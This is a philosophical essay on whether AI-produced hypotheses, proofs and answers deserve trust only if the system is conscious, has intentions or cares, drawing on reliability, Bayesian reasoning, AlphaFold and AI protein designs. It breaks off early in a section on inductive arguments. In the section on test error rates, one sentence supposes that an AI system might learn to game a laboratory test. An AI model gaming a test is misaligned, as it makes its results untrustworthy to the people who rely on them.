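# Whether an AI system must be conscious, intend or care for its hypotheses and arguments to be trusted

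## The question and the terms it uses

Whether people may trust what an artificial intelligence (AI) system tells them is a question in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and the justification of belief. Epistemologists long assumed that hypotheses and arguments come from people, who have experiences, mean something by their words and usually care whether they are wrong. AI systems now produce many hypotheses, arguments and answers, and philosophers and scientists disagree about whether these systems have any of those properties and whether it matters. On one view, readers have no good reason to believe a claim if its producer lacks these properties, however often such claims turn out true. On the rival view, readers need a good test or a good track record, and it doesn't matter whether the producer has an inner life.

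A single general-purpose AI system can produce quite different kinds of output for people to act on. OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra can conduct online research, draft summaries and analyse scientific data. Suppose one such system replies to three people. A biologist receives a proposal for a small protein that would attach to a chosen target in the human body. A mathematician receives a proof of a theorem. A hiker asks whether the spring above a mountain hut is safe to drink from. The system answers yes, and the hiker has no way to test the water.

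The protein and the proof have real counterparts. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described proteins that the company's models had designed by reasoning and writing code. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets. According to company figures reported in Faisal's *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (2026), 35 of the 322 designs in the main experiment bound, or 10.9 percent. Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) recounts that in the same month the number theorist Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, found a proof of the hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the proof as correct.

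The biologist can send the protein to a laboratory, and the mathematician can check the proof or have a program do so, but the hiker has only the reply. The hiker is like someone receiving testimony, who is told something and may come to know it on the teller's word. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, call such outputs testimony-like because they are fluent and often sound confident, and because readers use them in their own reasoning. Saying that a machine "answers" or "proposes" need not assume anything about its mind. As Andy Masley (2026) points out in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, people happily say that a forklift lifts things, although only humans and animals once did so.

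### How a language model produces text

The system in all three cases is a large language model. Its core is a neural network, a mathematical function with an enormous number of adjustable values, called parameters. A program cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the reply is complete. The probability of a whole reply w₁ … wₙ to a prompt x is therefore the product p(w₁ | x) · p(w₂ | x, w₁) · … · p(wₙ | x, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁).

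In the first stage of training, developers run the network over a vast body of text and adjust the parameters so that the tokens that actually came next receive higher probabilities. Predicting text as varied as chemistry papers and court judgments takes more than grammar. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, that a model stores a great deal of information about the world in its parameters during this stage, which users can retrieve by asking questions. In the next stage, fine-tuning, developers first train the model on examples of good replies (supervised learning). They then have it generate replies, score them, and adjust the parameters so that high-scoring replies become more probable (reinforcement learning). The score may come from a human rater, another model or an automatic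 check, such as a program that accepts or rejects a proof. The source of the score matters because a rater can judge a reply only by whether it seems correct to them.

This account does not show whether a language model experiences, intends or cares about anything. A complete description of a human brain in terms of firing neurons would not contain the words "pain" or "promise" either, even though people feel pain and make promises.

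### Consciousness, intention and caring

"Conscious" has at least two meanings, which the philosopher Ned Block separated in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995), still the standard reference. Phenomenal consciousness is experience. A system has it if there is something it is like to be that system. Block concedes that he cannot define it without circularity, so he gives examples instead, such as having a pain, or the difference between hearing a sound from the left and hearing it from the right. In *AI and Consciousness* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel also uses examples. He contrasts the sting you feel when you pinch the back of your hand, which is conscious, with your knowledge that pomegranates are red, which you already had five minutes ago but not consciously.

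According to Block's definition, which Stoljar quotes in *In Praise of Poise*, a state is access conscious if its content is ready for use as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. For example, someone who notices that the milk has run out can infer that there will be none for breakfast, mention it, and stop at the shop. Whether noticing also feels like something is a separate question. Masley observes that an AI system could share information across many of its internal processes at once without there being anything it is like to be that system.

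Block's main example is blindsight. Patients with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of the visual field, yet some of them can reliably guess whether a line there is vertical or horizontal when asked. The information has reached the brain, but the patients cannot reason from it or volunteer it. Several theorists inferred that the function of experience is to make information usable in reasoning. Block objects that these patients lack both kinds of consciousness of the line, so the theorists have attributed to experience a function that plainly belongs to access. It is easy to make the same mistake about machines by concluding that a good scientist must feel something because a good scientist must have evidence available for reasoning.

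"Intentional" is ambiguous in another way. In everyday English, doing something intentionally means doing it on purpose, and an intention is a plan to act, such as a plan to post a letter. Philosophers also use "intentionality" for the property of being about something. In an example of Schwitzgebel's, a person who sees rainclouds on the horizon has an experience about those particular clouds and no others, however similar. The person need not be planning anything. A street map is also about a city, but only because people draw and read it that way, which is usually called derived intentionality. In the hiker's case, the reply may be about the spring, at least as a map is about a city, even if nothing in the system intended to inform anyone.

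To care, as the word is used here, is to have something at stake, so that a mistake matters to whoever makes it. Someone can care about the truth or about a person. A carpenter who measures a shelf twice, knowing that nobody will inspect it, cares about getting the measurement right. A neighbour who phones after a snowstorm to ask whether an old man got home cares about him, and might soften bad news for that reason.

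### Reliability, reliance and trust

Reliability is the rate at which a process yields true or correct outputs of a given kind in given conditions. A kitchen thermometer may be accurate to within a degree in the oven and useless in the freezer, so a cook needs to know where it is reliable. The reliability of language models also varies by task. Karnatak and colleagues cite research on the "jagged frontier" of AI capability, where a model performs impressively on one task and fails unexpectedly on a similar one. The 10.9 percent from the protein experiment is a reliability figure for very small proteins and five targets, and it does not measure how often the same model is right about springs.

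To rely on something is to act on the assumption that it will perform as expected. One need not be certain that it will; in the philosopher Richard Holton's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* takes up, it is enough to plan around the supposition. People rely on alarm clocks in this way. Trust in the demanding philosophical sense is reliance plus something else, and philosophers dispute what that is, though goodwill is one well-known candidate. Annette Baier, whose work began much of the modern discussion, wrote that trusting "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". A sleeper is merely disappointed when the alarm clock breaks, but is let down when a brother who promised to knock on the door forgets.

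### Three versions of one thesis

The claim under test is that an output deserves trust only if a certain sort of producer stands behind it. It has three versions:

1. An output deserves trust only if its producer is conscious, in the phenomenal sense.
2. An output deserves trust only if its producer has intentions, above all the intention to tell the reader something.
3. An output deserves trust only if its producer cares, whether about the truth or about the reader.

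These claims are about what is necessary for trust, not what is sufficient. A swindler is conscious, has intentions and has a great deal at stake, but nobody should believe what he says about his investment fund. Still, "only if" makes these strong claims. The first version means that no output of an unconscious producer ever deserves trust, so one clear counterexample would refute it. A defender could then retreat to a narrower claim, for instance that the requirement holds for testimony but not for proofs, so we have to test each version against each kind of output separately. A weaker claim is that people who care tend to take more trouble and so make fewer mistakes. This may well be true, and no single counterexample would count against it.

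In the thesis, the "producer" is the system that generates the text. If the word also covered the engineers who built the system, every output would have a conscious producer and the first version would exclude nothing. "Deserves trust" has to mean that the reader would be right to rely on the output, by believing it or acting on it. If "trust" were meant in the demanding sense, with goodwill as part of it, the third version would be true by definition and the hiker would learn nothing from it about the water.

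Few authors state the thesis this directly. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) comes fairly close. It argues mainly that a language model has no internal mechanism for forming, holding or revising beliefs. On this view, the resulting problem does not depend on error rates, because even a model that seldom erred would substitute plausible wording for evaluating a claim. Belief is different from consciousness, intention or caring, so this view is related to the thesis but not quite an instance of it. Marchal and colleagues disagree. They acknowledge that some scholars deny that AI systems have justified beliefs and communicative intentions of the human kind, but hold that a system can produce justified outputs without understanding truth or having intentionality, as long as it reliably tracks the truth. This applies reliabilism, the theory that a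 belief is justified if a reliable process produced it.

The two papers disagree about where justification comes from. If it comes from the success rate of the process that produced a claim, a low error rate gives readers most of what they could want. But a low error rate is not enough if justification requires somebody to have weighed the claim. Anyone who holds this second view must still explain why the reader, a laboratory or a referee could not do the weighing.

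### Four things "value" can mean

People who ask whether a machine's hypothesis has any value may be asking any of four questions, which can have different answers: whether it is true, whether it is worth pursuing, whether they are justified in believing it, and whether its producer deserves credit.

Take one of the 35 successful protein designs on the day before the laboratory tested it. The statement that this protein binds its target was already true, since binding depends on the shape and chemistry of the two molecules. A biologist who knew only the general success rate would not have been justified in believing it, because nearly nine designs in ten failed. The design was worth pursuing all the same. If each design has a 10.9 percent chance of binding, independently of the others, the probability that a batch of 20 contains at least one that binds is 1 − 0.891²⁰, or about 90 percent.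 (Independence is a generous assumption, as designs for the same target may well share the same faults.)

Credit is harder to assign. GPT-6.2 produced the designs, but Faisal reports that specialist biology tools handled some key steps, and a partner company, Onava, did the laboratory work. Some philosophers would add that a system without intentions earns no credit for anything. If they are right, GPT-6.2 deserves no praise for the protein, but that gives a biologist who has the laboratory's results no reason to doubt them, or to conclude that the protein fails to bind or that testing it wasted money.

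The hiker's belief can also be true without being justified. Karnatak and colleagues point out that a user may accept a correct output after examining the evidence, or because the interface encourages deference whatever the quality of the answer. A hiker who believes the reply because it sounds assured may be right about the spring and still have had no good reason to drink. Karnatak and colleagues therefore regard accuracy as insufficient. They also require that a system make the limits of its competence plain, let users inspect and contest its output, and treat users as people with knowledge of their own. This demanding standard concerns how the system functions in relation to its user, and they explicitly decline to assume that AI systems have beliefs, knowledge or self-awareness.

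### An open question that the thesis can do without

Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether any present AI system is phenomenally conscious. Seth, Block and Tononi argued in *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be* (*Nature*, October 2026) that silicon-based AI is unlikely to be or become conscious. The cognitive neuroscientist Steve Fleming replied in *Unconscious by default?* (2026) that they define intelligence so broadly, as performing functions, that any capacity a scientist could measure in a machine would count as more intelligence and never as a sign of consciousness. Schwitzgebel thinks that nobody knows whether any present system is conscious, and that nobody will know before companies have built thousands or millions of disputably conscious systems. He cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, in which a quarter expected conscious AI within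 ten years and 70 percent expected it by 2100.

We can test the thesis in the meantime, because it concerns what follows if a producer lacks a property. We can suppose that the system has no experience at all, and ask whether the mathematician has lost any reason to accept a proof she has checked line by line. We can also suppose that its experience is as rich as a human being's, and ask whether this gives the hiker a new reason to drink. If neither supposition changes their reasons, the system's experience was not one of those reasons. The same test works for intention and caring.

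Accepting the first version of the thesis would also have a drawback while the facts about machine consciousness remain unknown. If Schwitzgebel is right, nobody could then tell whether any AI output deserves trust, including the design of a protein that a laboratory has already found to bind its target. A defender might answer that the biologist in that case trusts the laboratory and no longer the model.

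## Hypotheses: their origin and their tests

The defender's answer, that the biologist now trusts the laboratory rather than the model, separates a hypothesis from how someone came up with it. Philosophers of science call how people arrive at an idea the context of discovery, and how they test and support it the context of justification. The terms go back to Hans Reichenbach in 1938, and Karl Popper had made much the same distinction in 1934. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, Popper thought that how a new idea occurs to someone might interest psychologists but was "irrelevant to the logical analysis of scientific knowledge". He thought a logician should ask whether the idea is testable and whether it contradicts other statements.

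The same experiments can test a chemist's hypothesis and a machine's, so anyone deciding whether to believe either should look mainly at the results. If Popper is right, only the results matter, and the thesis that only a certain sort of producer deserves trust does not apply to hypotheses. That is nearly right, but tests sometimes give wrong results, so what a passed test proves depends partly on how often the source is right. Researchers also cannot test everything, and have to choose between hypotheses before they have any results.

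### Kekulé's dream

The usual illustration is August Kekulé, the nineteenth-century German chemist who said he got the idea that the benzene molecule is a ring from a dream about a snake with its tail in its mouth. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi points out in *AI4Science and the Context Distinction* that the dream gives the hypothesis no evidential support. Chemists would have had the same reasons to accept the idea if it had come to Kekulé in the shower. The story may not be true, and the philosophers Eamon Duede and Daniel Friedman call such tales "probably apocryphal" in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*. The argument doesn't depend on the story being true, because chemists would not have to revise the structure of benzene if they learned that Kekulé had invented the dream.

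The genetic fallacy is accepting or rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from. Mizrahi takes an example from a logic textbook by Wesley Salmon, that of dismissing the theory of relativity because Einstein was Jewish. The philosopher of science Ronald Giere has suggested that Reichenbach had such dismissals in mind and wanted a theory of knowledge that allowed no distinction between "Jewish" and "Aryan" science.

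The story of the dream suggests that chemists can justify a hypothesis without asking where it came from. But it does not show that something without any experience could have come up with a good hypothesis. Dreams are experiences, so a dreaming chemist is conscious in the phenomenal sense.

### Whether good hypotheses take imagination

Many people would say that coming up with a hypothesis takes imagination, and the word covers different things. In *Can AI imagine?*, the philosopher Michael Stuart describes someone who sees a passer-by give water to a thirsty stray cat. The onlooker might picture adopting the cat, and seem to hear its meows and feel its soapy fur in the bath. This is mental imagery, which resembles perceiving something that is not there. Or the onlooker might wonder what would have happened without the water, and reason that since people last about a week without water,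 and cats are smaller and furry, this one might not have lasted long in the heat. This is supposing that something is so and working out what follows, which requires no mental pictures.

If imagery has to be felt, only a conscious being can have it, but supposing does not obviously require consciousness. Stuart notes that game-playing programs such as DreamerV3 already do something like supposing when they simulate possible moves to evaluate them. Sceptics reply that real imagination also requires intentionality, agency and contact with an environment. Stuart expects this dispute to go on forever because he thinks imagination is an essentially contested concept, like art or democracy. People agree on the clear examples of such a concept, but each has an account of them that they have reason to keep.

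The biologist doesn't need to settle that dispute to ask whether a process without imagery can produce good hypotheses. There is fairly direct evidence that it can. In the late 1970s Pat Langley, working with Herbert Simon, wrote the first versions of BACON, a program that searched tables of measurements for simple regularities, such as a quantity that stays constant or two quantities that vary in proportion. Given the right data, it recovered Kepler's third law of planetary motion. Hardly anyone would credit BACON with mental pictures. But people had helped it a good deal by choosing the data and the kind of law to look for, and the law was already known.

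Later programs have found things that nobody knew. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, report that Krenn's programs have designed physics experiments that no human physicist could find, and that laboratories have since built many of them. In 2017, one design revealed a new way to entangle photons. Physicists usually need weeks to understand why such a design works, so the idea did not begin as a picture in a physicist's mind.

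Duede and Friedman describe a case in which researchers used a language model to find new rules for online bin packing. In this problem, items of various sizes arrive one at a time, and a program must put each into a bin of fixed capacity without knowing what will come next, using as few bins as possible. One standard rule puts the item in the first bin with room for it, and another puts it where it will leave the least space. The researchers had the model write new rules as short pieces of code. A second program ran each rule on sample items, discarded rules that overfilled a bin, and scored the rest by the number of bins they used. The researchers then gave high-scoring rules back to the model and prompted it to improve on them. After about a million rounds, they had a better rule, which packs items tightly but avoids leaving gaps too small to use.

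If there was any supposing here, the two programs shared it. The language model proposed possibilities, and the scoring program worked out their consequences by counting bins. Nobody knows for certain whether the language model experienced anything, but the count would have been the same either way. GPT-6.2, the OpenAI model behind the protein designs, worked similarly on one target, a receptor in the immune system. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix, it proposed how a small protein and the receptor might interact, then wrote and ran code to explore which shapes and amino acids would support that interaction.

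Krenn and Champion raise the further question of whether creativity requires a special process such as intentional reasoning. The standard definition of creativity does not mention one, since it requires only that the product be new and useful. In 2013 IBM's project Chef Watson turned both conditions into numbers in order to invent recipes. It estimated how pleasant a dish would taste from data on flavour compounds and human ratings. For novelty it used Bayesian surprise, which measures how far an observation d changes a set of beliefs about the possibilities h:

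Σ P(h | d) · log [P(h | d) / P(h)]

The sum is zero if the observation changes nothing. Chefs found many of the resulting recipes both novel and good, although the program had never tasted anything. Its usefulness score, however, depended on people who had. So experience may be necessary somewhere in making a recipe, even if whatever proposes the recipe has none.

### What the test adds and what the source adds

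Suppose that a laboratory test passes 95 percent of true hypotheses and 2 percent of false ones. Its likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.02 = 47.5, which means that a true hypothesis is 47.5 times as likely to pass as a false one. Bayes's theorem gives the effect of a pass:

odds after the test = odds before the test × 47.5

If readers have nothing else to go on, the odds before the test depend on how often the source is right. A source that is right 1 time in 10 gives odds of 1 to 9, and a pass raises them to 47.5 to 9, a probability of about 0.84. A source that is right 1 time in 100 gives odds of 1 to 99, and a pass raises them to 47.5 to 99, a probability of about 0.32.

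| Out of 10,000 hypotheses | Source right 1 time in 10 | Source right 1 time in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 1,000 | 100 |
| False | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| True and pass the test | 950 | 95 |
| False and pass the test | 180 | 198 |
| Share of passes that are true | 0.84 | 0.32 |

The poorer source produces so many false hypotheses that the few that pass the test outnumber the true ones that pass. A reader should therefore believe a hypothesis from the better source and doubt one from the poorer source, even though both passed the same test. A hypothesis that passes this test is more likely true than false only if its source is right more than about 2 percent of the time.

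Popper's division is too sharp for a case like this, but it becomes more accurate with further testing. If both hypotheses also pass a second test of the same quality, whose errors are independent of the first test's, the probabilities rise to about 0.996 and 0.96, so the source makes little practical difference. These probabilities hold only if the 2 percent figure is right for the source in question, which it may not be if a system has learned to game the test.

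The calculation lets the origin of a hypothesis affect how far we believe it, which Mizrahi's account of the genetic fallacy permits. He allows that an idea's origin can bear on its correctness, and denies only that its correctness follows from its origin. Anyone who thinks the origin relevant has to present it as evidence and defend it. Einstein's ancestry had no bearing on whether his physics was true, but a track record can be defended as evidence, because a source that has often been right about similar things is more likely to be right again.

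### Where consciousness would enter the calculation

Let T be the statement that the hypothesis is true, O the output together with its test results, R the reliability of the source for hypotheses of this kind, and C the fact that the source is conscious. The claim that reliability screens off consciousness is then:

P(T | O, R, C) = P(T | O, R)

The equation means that once readers know the output, its test results and how often the source is right, learning that the source is conscious should not change their confidence. If a conscious chemist and an unconscious machine are each right 1 time in 10, and their latest hypotheses have both passed the test, each hypothesis has a 0.84 probability of being right. The chemist might do much worse without her conscious experiences, but the figure of 1 in 10 already includes whatever they contribute to her accuracy, so adding more for consciousness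 would count it twice. The same equation holds if C stands for having intentions or for caring.

R is an average, so it can combine conditions with different success rates. If the chemist has better ideas when she is wide awake than when she is half asleep, learning which state she was in should change our confidence in a particular idea, even if we know her overall record. But once we know the success rate for each state and use the one that applied, the fact about her mind gives us no further reason to change our confidence. The equation is compatible with consciousness making some producers more reliable. It rules out only that consciousness gives readers a reason for belief apart from reliability. The equation fails for hypotheses about the producer's own mind, such as a system's statement that it is in pain, because C is then part of what makes the statement true.

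If nobody knows R, facts about the source's mind can be evidence about it. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that an unfamiliar source is right 1 time in 10 or 1 time in 100. A hypothesis from that source that passes the test then has a probability of about 0.73. If the reader learns something about the source's mind that makes the better record 80 percent likely, the probability rises to 0.81, and if it makes the worse record 80 percent likely, the probability falls to 0.58. People use this kind of evidence all the time, for example when they discount a drunk's theories, and they can do so because they have long experience of how drink affects human judgment. Nobody has comparable experience of how consciousness affects the accuracy of machines, or an agreed way to tell which machines are conscious. It is far easier to count how many of a machine's hypotheses turn out true. A reader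 who does not know R would therefore usually do better to measure it that way, or to look at other evidence about it, such as the reasoning an AI agent has written down, than to ask whether the machine is conscious.

### The protein designs as a measured case

GPT-6.2's protein designs are a real example of such a count. Of 322 designs, 35 succeeded, so R is about 11 percent, close to that of the better source in the table. This rate applies to only one kind of task. In the same project, OpenAI also had its models redesign the parts of antibodies that bind to a target, which is easier because a working molecule already exists. Phoenix reports that 128 of 182 new sequences for nanobodies, a small type of antibody, bound their targets (70 percent). Of 272 redesigned fragments of therapeutic antibodies, 179 kept their ability to bind (66 percent). A biologist who applied the 70 percent rate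 to a completely new protein would greatly overestimate the chance of success.

The 11 percent success rate is also for the whole procedure, not GPT-6.2 alone, because specialised programs supplied the amino-acid sequences for its designs and selected the candidates for the laboratory. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design program, reported 19 percent. At that rate, again assuming independence, a laboratory would need to test 11 designs instead of 20 for a 90 percent chance of at least one success. The figures come from separate experiments, so this is only a rough comparison. Biologists with a limited budget have good reason to consider that difference when choosing a program, but knowing whether either program has experiences would not help them decide.

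Laboratory results can be wrong too. If the binding test had the error rates in the example above, which are assumed here only for illustration, about 29 of the 35 successes would be real and 6 would be false alarms. To find the false alarms, researchers would run a different test on all 35. A computed success is weaker evidence than a laboratory one. On MotifBench, which checks by calculation whether designed proteins keep a required structural feature, OpenAI's newest internal model scored 43.7 percent against 27.8 percent for RFdiffusion, but these designs have not yet been tested in a laboratory.

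### Opaque systems in the laboratory

Mizrahi bases a practical rule on the distinction between the contexts of discovery and justification. Most AI systems in science are opaque, meaning that scientists know their inputs and outputs but cannot follow what happens in between. His main example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. He argues that as long as such systems remain opaque, scientists should use them for discovery and not for justification. They may take an idea from AlphaFold much as they might take one from a dream, but "the computer said so" should never be a reason to believe it. He adds that people who defer to a machine can too easily blame it when things go wrong.

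The permissive half of the rule is sensible, but Mizrahi's argument does not support the full prohibition. He reasons that people can use a process to justify a claim only if they can explain how the process works. Yet the calculation above used only the test's two error rates, not its mechanism. Customs officers rely on sniffer dogs without knowing how a dog tells one smell from another, because they can hide packages and count how many the dog finds. Mizrahi could answer that error rates hold only under the conditions in which they were measured, and that people who understand a mechanism can often predict when it will fail. This is a good reason to prefer a transparent test to an opaque one with the same record, but it does not justify giving the opaque one no weight.

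His argument about explanation is stronger. He quotes protein scientists who compare AlphaFold's predictions to skipping to the last scene of a film, so that we know how it ends but not why. A biologist may have excellent reasons to believe that a protein has a certain shape and still not know how the protein folds into that shape.

Duede had earlier reached a related view in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), though he offers it more as reassurance than as a restriction. In his view, opacity matters only where scientists treat a network's output as a claim that itself needs justifying. If the output only points them to a promising hypothesis, they will have to justify the hypothesis some other way, so it doesn't matter that nobody can follow how the network arrived at it.

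Rathkopf (2026), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, replies that discovery and justification are often intertwined, and that AlphaFold is an example. AlphaFold 3 generates many candidate structures by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Sometimes it produces a compact fold for a stretch of protein that has no stable shape. Its developers therefore built checks around the generator. One part of the network learns to predict errors, and a ranking procedure combines these predictions with knowledge from chemistry. It penalises candidates in which atoms from different chains overlap, and favours those that leave more of the protein exposed to its surroundings, since disordered stretches tend to be loose. The user receives the highest-ranking structure with confidence scores for its regions. The developers tested whether low scores pick out the disordered regions in proteins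 from outside the training data.

The structure has already gone through a good deal of testing by the time a biologist sees it. Rathkopf concludes that reliability belongs to the whole workflow, which can be reliable even if its generator keeps making mistakes. This also fits how scientists use the program. Mizrahi himself cites the Nobel committee's statement that AlphaFold2 has predicted the structures of virtually all the 200 million identified proteins. Much of the benefit would disappear if every user had to confirm a structure by experiment before relying on it.

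Rathkopf's reply weakens Mizrahi's rule more than the distinction behind it. The rule assigns opaque machines to one stage of research, but AlphaFold 3 is not confined to that stage. The distinction survives because most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, do not take it to be about time. How a structure came about and what supports it are different questions, even when one program helps to answer both. The support can even come before the idea. In *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, Khosrowi describes how biologists at Imperial College London asked Google's AI co-scientist, which generates research hypotheses, how genes move between bacteria. Its top-ranked hypothesis matched a mechanism they had already confirmed by experiment but not yet published.

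Opacity is also different from lacking a mind, since human beings have minds and are still opaque. Duede and Friedman remark that scientists are notorious for not knowing how they arrive at their discoveries. Someone who rejected a hypothesis merely because its producer's workings were hidden would have to reject most human hypotheses too.

### Which hypotheses are worth pursuing

Before anyone tests a hypothesis, someone has to decide that it is worth testing. For this reason, the philosopher Larry Laudan placed a context of pursuit between discovery and justification. Kenneth Schaffner similarly distinguished weak evaluation, which gives reasons to take a hypothesis seriously, from strong evaluation, which gives reasons to accept it as true or nearly true.

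This choice already involves a judgment about the source. Suppose each test costs c, each true hypothesis is worth v to the laboratory, and p is the probability that a given hypothesis is true. Ignoring errors in the test, a hypothesis is worth testing if p · v is greater than c. If a true hypothesis is worth 50 times the cost of a test, the laboratory should test ideas from a source that is right 1 time in 10 and ignore a source that is right 1 time in 100, unless it has some other reason to favour a particular idea. It must choose before it has any results. According to Rathkopf, AlphaFold's developers similarly won funding well before large-scale validation because they could give theoretical reasons to expect reliable predictions.

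AI systems now also advise scientists on what to pursue. Khosrowi discusses SciMuse, a project of Krenn's that used a language model to generate 4,400 research ideas. More than a hundred research group leaders from Germany's Max Planck Society rated how interesting the ideas were. Nearly a quarter of the ideas scored 4 or 5 out of 5, and the developers then trained further systems to predict the ratings. Krenn and Champion admit that they still cannot explain what makes an idea interesting. Other systems use past publications to predict which topics scientists will connect next.

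Khosrowi objects that accurately predicting what scientists will study does not show that those topics are worth studying. Scientists may combine two topics because well-connected institutes work on them, or because funding is available. Someone who recommends a project because it is likely to happen anyway has moved from "is" to "ought" without an argument. The problem gets worse once scientists follow the recommendations, since a system may then appear accurate only because people did what it predicted. Khosrowi asks for an independent standard of what is worth pursuing and finds that the developers of these systems have not provided one.

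Such a standard would have to include values. No one can tell from the publication record whether a drug for a rare disease is worth more than a better battery. Someone does seem to need to care here, because v in the formula stands for how much a result matters to somebody. But that can be the biologist or the patients she works for, and the source of the hypothesis need not care. Khosrowi mentions, without accepting or rejecting it, a stronger view that discoveries are significant only if humans had the right part in deciding that they are. Even this view places a condition only on the people who choose the goals, not on whatever proposes the hypotheses. He warns that dividing the work this way is not always easy, since researchers often discover what they value only as the work goes on.

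### Credit for a discovery

Some philosophers argue that AI systems cannot make discoveries because they lack abilities that a discoverer needs. Duede and Friedman examine three of these. The first two are competence in the field and the ability to reflect on that competence, which Duede and Friedman call meta-reflection. According to Marianna Bergamaschi Ganapini, a finding counts as a scientific discovery only if it expresses the finder's competence and the finder is capable of this reflection. The third is broad knowledge of the domain. Marta Halina has argued that AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, lacked this kind of breadth because it could not apply its skill to other games.

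These requirements explain some ordinary judgments well. In 1974 farmers digging a well in China struck fragments of the Terracotta Army, the clay soldiers buried to guard the tomb of the First Emperor. Most people would say that the farmers found the army but did not make a scientific discovery. In 2004 palaeontologists who had searched the Canadian Arctic for years did make one when they uncovered *Tiktaalik*, a fossil from the transition between fish and land animals. They knew what was missing from the fossil record, where to look for it and how to recognise it.

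Duede and Friedman's counterexample is Jocelyn Bell Burnell. In 1967, as a second-year doctoral student monitoring the chart recorder of a new radio telescope, she noticed a mark that recurred at regular intervals, which she called "scruff". She could not explain it or tell whether it conflicted with any theory in astrophysics, but it looked unlike the rest of the record. She collected more data and took them to her supervisor, Antony Hewish. The source turned out to be a pulsar, the first ever observed. Hewish shared a Nobel Prize for the discovery and she did not, which many people regard as unjust because they think she discovered the pulsar. Duede and Friedman say that if these people are right, a discoverer does not need the competence, the meta-reflection or the broad knowledge.

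A defender of the requirements can reasonably reply that picking out an odd mark on a long chart, and seeing that it deserves another look, is itself a competence that a research student in radio astronomy acquires. A discovery can also take a long time. Thomas Kuhn argued that nobody can say exactly when oxygen was discovered, or by whom, and Bell Burnell knew a great deal about the pulsar's signal by the time it was recognized as more than scruff. The case therefore counts against a demanding version of the requirements, on which the finder must understand the finding from the outset, but not against a milder one. It also has no bearing on whether a discoverer needs consciousness or motives. Duede and Friedman themselves say that Bell Burnell persisted because she was inquisitive and motivated.

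Duede and Friedman rely on cases such as the bin-packing rule to show discovery without those properties. They propose that a discoverer is anyone or anything that succeeds in revealing or closing a gap in knowledge. Bell Burnell revealed a gap, and the bin-packing system closed one that mathematicians already knew about. On this account, the farmers did neither, because they came upon the soldiers by accident. Some scientists object that a discoverer must also have a certain standing in the scientific community, for instance as someone who can give reasons and answer for them. Duede and Friedman concede that present AI systems usually lack this standing, and they do not think such systems should win Nobel Prizes.

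The dispute about credit does not settle what a finding is worth. The farmers who struck the Terracotta Army get no credit as discoverers, but the find transformed archaeologists' knowledge of ancient China. In the nineteenth century, Ignaz Semmelweis found that hand-washing reduced deaths from fever in a maternity ward. His colleagues gave him little credit, but hand-washing still protected the women. Conversely, if a chemist reasons carefully from good data to a hypothesis and the next experiment refutes it, she deserves praise for her work, but nobody should believe the hypothesis.

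The abilities the critics demand are useful, as Duede and Friedman acknowledge. A scientist who can explain why her finding matters, and who knows the limits of her methods, helps others decide where to spend their time and money. If a machine produces thousands of hypotheses but cannot do this reliably, somebody else has to sort them.

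## Arguments and proofs that readers can check

A hypothesis needs a test because nothing in it shows whether it is true. An argument, by contrast, supports its conclusion with statements, called premises, and steps that lead from them to the conclusion. Readers who check the premises and the steps can believe the conclusion without taking anyone's word for it. A report, such as the reply that the spring is safe, contains only the conclusion, so its readers have to ask how often its source is right.

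### Two arguments at the hut

Suppose the hiker finds an unsigned note on the table in the mountain hut:

1. This hut has 12 bunks.
2. Tonight it has 13 guests.
3. Therefore, if every guest sleeps in a bunk, at least two guests will share one.

A hiker reads a note arguing that if 13 guests all sleep in a hut's 12 bunks, at least two must share. She can count the bunks and guests herself. To check the reasoning, she can suppose that nobody shares. Each bunk then holds at most one guest, so 12 bunks hold at most 12 guests, and the thirteenth has to sleep somewhere else. The argument is valid, which means that its conclusion cannot be false if its premises are true. The note could have been written by the warden, a language model, or a guest who did not care who slept where. Once the hiker has counted, learning who wrote it would not change what she should believe about the bunks.

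The note is therefore a counterexample to all three versions of the thesis. A defender could reply, as with the protein, that the hiker now trusts her own counting instead of the note. That is a fair description, but a defender who accepts it gives up the thesis for every argument that readers can check in full, because they are right to rely on the conclusion whatever produced it.

Now suppose she asks the AI system for its reasons for saying that the spring is safe, and it replies:

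1. The spring contained no harmful bacteria when a laboratory tested it in June.
2. No harmful bacteria have got into it since.
3. Spring water without harmful bacteria is safe to drink.
4. Therefore, the water is safe to drink.

This argument is valid too, but the hiker cannot check the first two premises from the hut. She depends on the system for them as much as she did for the bare "yes". The reasons still help her a little. She may know that spring water can contain arsenic, which makes the third premise false. She will also doubt the second premise if she sees sheep grazing uphill.

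### Evidence left out

Adding a premise to a valid deductive argument cannot make it invalid. If the premises are true, nothing that the author left out can make the conclusion false. But most arguments outside mathematics are inductive. Their premises make the conclusion probable without guaranteeing it, and further information can overturn the argument.

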